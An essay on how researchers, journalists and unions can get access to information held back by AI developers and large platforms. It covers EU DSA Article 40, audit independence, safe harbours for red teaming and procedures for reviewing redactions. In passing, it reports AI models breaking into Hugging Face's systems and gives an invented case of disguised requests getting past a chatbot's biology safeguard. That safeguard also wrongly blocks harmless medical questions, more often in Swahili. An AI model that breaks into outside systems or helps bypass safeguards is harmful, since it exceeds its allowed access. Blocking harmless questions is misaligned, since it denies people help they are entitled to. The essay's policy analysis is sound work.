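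Later evidence may also have weakened the case for some restrictions. In the follow-up, two of four updated screening programs reliably caught redesigned proteins even when a customer ordered the DNA in pieces of 50 letters, and upgrades improved the other two. Wittmann and colleagues also cite laboratory tests on harmless proteins, which suggest that current design tools may not be able to disguise a protein enough to evade the updated software while keeping it functional. If so, the old sequences add less risk than they did in 2023, at least where companies use the updated software. Microsoft's announcement provides for releasing material once the risk has fallen, but someone has to decide to reassess that risk.

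### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The IBBIS scheme exists because the people who held the information wanted to share it. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data that a company would rather not share. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

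Suppose a university researcher suspects that a social network shows fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs to women. She would go through these steps:

1. She applies through an online portal to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, which for most of the American companies is Ireland. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, and show that she needs the data and can protect them.
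2. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request that specifies the data and how the researcher will get them, for instance in a secure facility.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request.
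4. The regulator rules on the objection within 15 days. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation.
5. The researcher does her study and must publish the results free of charge. The platform has no right to approve them first.

These rules are stricter with companies than California's SB 53, which lets a developer decide what to redact as a trade secret. Under Article 40, a platform can also object that data contains trade secrets, but a regulator weighs the objection, and the Act's preamble says commercial interests should not lead to refusing data the research needs. A researcher whom the regulator rejects is in a weaker position, because she can appeal only if her national law allows it.

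The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The regulator has about four months to decide, with another month for objections, and the research itself takes time, so few finished studies of non-public data could have appeared within the first year.

A separate part of Article 40, in force since 2023, covers public data on platforms and has so far led mostly to disputes. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made researchers go through burdensome procedures and often left them with incomplete or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

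Whether Article 40 applies to an AI chatbot depends on how the company offers it. A chatbot that answers one person privately does not obviously count as a platform, which the Act defines as a service that spreads its users' content to the public. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began considering whether to designate it. A chatbot can also be covered as part of a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over the risks of building Grok into its service. Article 40 does not cover hiring software that a vendor sells directly to employers.

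### Who can get in

The Digital Services Act lists discrimination and privacy violations among the risks that researchers may study, but not working conditions. A researcher could still ask how many moderators a platform employs for each language, because staffing affects how well the platform controls harmful content. Questions about the moderators' pay or trauma would be harder to justify.

Most schemes for AI models are narrower. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites life sciences organisations to describe themselves and their planned use. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would match access to a tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. Anthropic vets security teams and life scientists for access to Mythos. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want embedded evaluators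 to cover first the monitoring of a company's own AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether the company's models behave as intended.

Even general proposals tend to leave out present harms. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call for tiered disclosure but put algorithmic bias and the displacement of workers outside their scope. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would have auditors examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A biased hiring model might count as unintended behaviour, and a leak of users' data would count as a security failure, but the list doesn't plainly cover harms to data labellers.

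| Who wants access | Non-public platform data under Article 40 | Public platform data under Article 40 | IBBIS data | An embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher on bias | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but the data would not help | Only if invited |
| Journalist | Only through a research organisation | Doubtful at a commercial newspaper | Possibly, with a good reason | Only if invited |
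| Trade union | Only through a research organisation | Possibly, for its researchers | Possibly, but the data would not help | Only if invited |
| Rejected job applicant | No | No | No | No |

A poor university may be eligible for access and still not get it, because it has to prove that it can keep the data secure, which takes specialist staff and equipment. Secure facilities run by another organisation would help, since the university would no longer need its own.

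It makes sense to vet biologists more carefully than sociologists, because the restricted material is dangerous in biology and mostly harmless in research on bias. Vetted access is often the wrong remedy for people who investigate present harms, because they can be shown facts such as what labellers earn or how a hiring model scored on a bias test without an identity check. If a developer moved such facts from a public report into a vetted programme, it could claim to have widened access while shutting out journalists, unions and the labellers.

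People affected by a decision sometimes have a right to information that requires no vetting. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court used EU data protection law to order Uber to tell a group of union-backed drivers more about automated decisions that affected them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. If the credit agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which would weigh the two sides' interests. An applicant can get an explanation of her own case this way, but not the records of thousands of others that she would need to prove discrimination.

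### When the developer chooses its examiner

Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, called a similar arrangement "independence by permission".

To limit this influence, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, would oversee the auditors. They also recommend exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is a levy like the yearly fee the EU already charges very large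 platforms to fund the Commission's supervision of them.

Vetoes over publication are harder to defend. Charnock, Williams and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place, when, and for what purpose. They think the clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but accept that it would let a company hide unfavourable findings. The duty to announce the assessment reduces this problem. If ten developers are assessed and six publish reports, readers can at least ask the other four why they did not. Without the announcements, readers would see six favourable reports and not know that the other four assessments had taken place.

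The scope of an assessment, like a veto, can keep findings out of a report. An evaluator studying how a company monitors its AI agents might come across a bias test the company never published. Under the terms Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe, information clearly outside the agreed scope could be left out of the report as long as the omission did not hide a serious safety concern. The evaluator might have to become a whistleblower to tell anyone about the test. A better contract would let evaluators report evidence of illegal discrimination wherever they found it.

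Cost also limits who can do this work. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, they spent roughly $400,000 on AI to help examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. Few unions could pay that much, but most audits of present harms cost far less. For example, the researchers who extracted personal data from ChatGPT spent $200 on queries.

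### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Researchers who collect their own data avoid many of these problems, but the company can still shut them out. The Ad Observatory at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues used the data to study who was paying to influence whom, and to find political advertisements missing from Facebook's public archive.

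Facebook told them to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, a tool for following how posts spread. Facebook said the extension broke its rules on automated collection and endangered users' privacy, and it cited its 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Facebook had some reason to be careful, because a few years earlier an academic's app had gathered data on up to 87 million users for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and found that it collected advertisements, not personal posts or information about users' friends. Two days after the ban, a senior FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

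Facebook had instead offered the researchers a dataset of political advertisements from the months before the 2020 election. A team at Princeton University turned down similar data because the contract let Facebook review their work before publication. So the company could cite privacy to stop data collection it did not control and steer researchers towards data it controlled. AI developers can do the same by closing the account of anyone whose tests of their models break the terms of use.

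*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for outside researchers. In a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow agreed rules for reporting their findings. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts for that research, or at least to give them a fair appeal. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that the developer would not choose which researchers are protected.

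Computer security already has a version of the legal promise. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, the US government's cybersecurity agency recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and commit not to take legal action over it. Bias researchers need the same protection because they often have to invent applicants or send thousands of unusual requests. In a case brought by researchers who planned to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination, a US federal judge ruled in 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms was not a crime under the main federal hacking law. A company could still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

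An attacker who gets caught could abuse a safe harbour by claiming to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to get approval in advance and report their findings would make this harder, and Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice. A safe harbour also leaves researchers with only black-box access. It would have protected Edelson's team from the ban, but it would not give anyone a developer's training data or internal test results.

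### Rules for secrecy itself

A rule can limit what a company may keep secret, instead of deciding who gets access to the secrets. STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues, does this for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it report which threat a test addresses, how people wrote and graded the questions, how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed, how it scored, how human experts or novices did on the same test, and what the developer concluded. They can provide nearly all of this without publishing dangerous questions. Someone who doubts that a model is dangerous enough to justify its restrictions could then check the developer's argument.

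STREAM is voluntary and does not cover bias or privacy. But its headings would also suit a report on a hiring test, which could give the number of applicant pairs, the instructions and the size of the gap.

STREAM does not settle who decides whether a particular omission is justified. Navaie (2026) proposes a procedure for that in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie checked ten published AI safety papers and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person judged it, but it suggests that readers often have only the authors' word.

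Under the proposal, a committee has to approve each restriction. Its members include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, though a company may sometimes use its own safety team as the expert. They must answer five questions in writing:

- Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
- How plausible is this, and how much harm would it do?
- Could redaction, summaries or vetted access reduce the risk?
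- Which level of disclosure applies: fully public, public with redactions, shared with vetted outsiders, or delayed?
- On what date, or after what event, will someone reconsider?

A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log records the kind of material withheld, the access level, the review date and the committee members' names. Anyone can challenge a restriction for being too broad, a committee for being too close to the authors, or a delay for running past its date. A new committee then decides the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

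### One redaction, step by step

Suppose a developer removes a page from a new chatbot's system card and writes "public safety" in its place. In this invented example, the page lists twelve disguised requests that got past the chatbot's biology safeguard. It also includes a table showing that the safeguard wrongly blocked 3 per cent of harmless medical questions in English and 11 per cent in Swahili, and a note of what the contractors who wrote the questions earned.

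The developer is using the system card to justify releasing the model, so Navaie's strictest rules apply. They require a standing committee with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments on people.

The committee first asks who could misuse the page. Someone with biological training might copy the twelve requests to get help the model would otherwise refuse. Nobody could use the Swahili error rate or the contractors' pay to hurt anyone, so those two items fail the test and go back into the system card.

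The committee needs to know whether the requests still work and whether the answers would add much to what a textbook contains. Suppose the developer shows that nine still work and that some of the answers would save a skilled person months. The committee then looks for a way to withhold less. The developer can publish the number of successful requests and say that disguising a question sometimes works. It can give the exact wording to vetted testers who can help repair the safeguard. The committee schedules a review for when the developer updates the safeguard or in six months, whichever comes first.

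The public can now read all but twelve lines of a page that was previously unavailable. A clinic in Kenya can see that the chatbot will refuse its patients more often than it refuses English speakers, and can ask the developer to fix the problem.

The procedure could still fail if the log described the missing page only as "safeguard test results", because nobody outside would know that the Swahili table existed, so nobody would appeal. The log should name each kind of information, such as "error rates by language". The procedure also doesn't require any committee member to know about discrimination or labour, so the members might not notice which items matter to the people affected.

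A developer could also claim instead that the contractors' pay is commercially confidential. Navaie accepts commercial confidentiality as grounds for restricting material, but the five questions are about misuse, so they give the committee no way to judge a claim about trade secrets. The committee would need to ask which competitor would gain from disclosure, how much, and whether the public's interest in knowing the pay outweighs that gain.

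Developers have little reason to submit to such a committee voluntarily, but a legislature could require them to do so whenever an outsider challenges a redaction. In California, the committee would have the unredacted text to review, because SB 53 already requires developers to keep it for five years.
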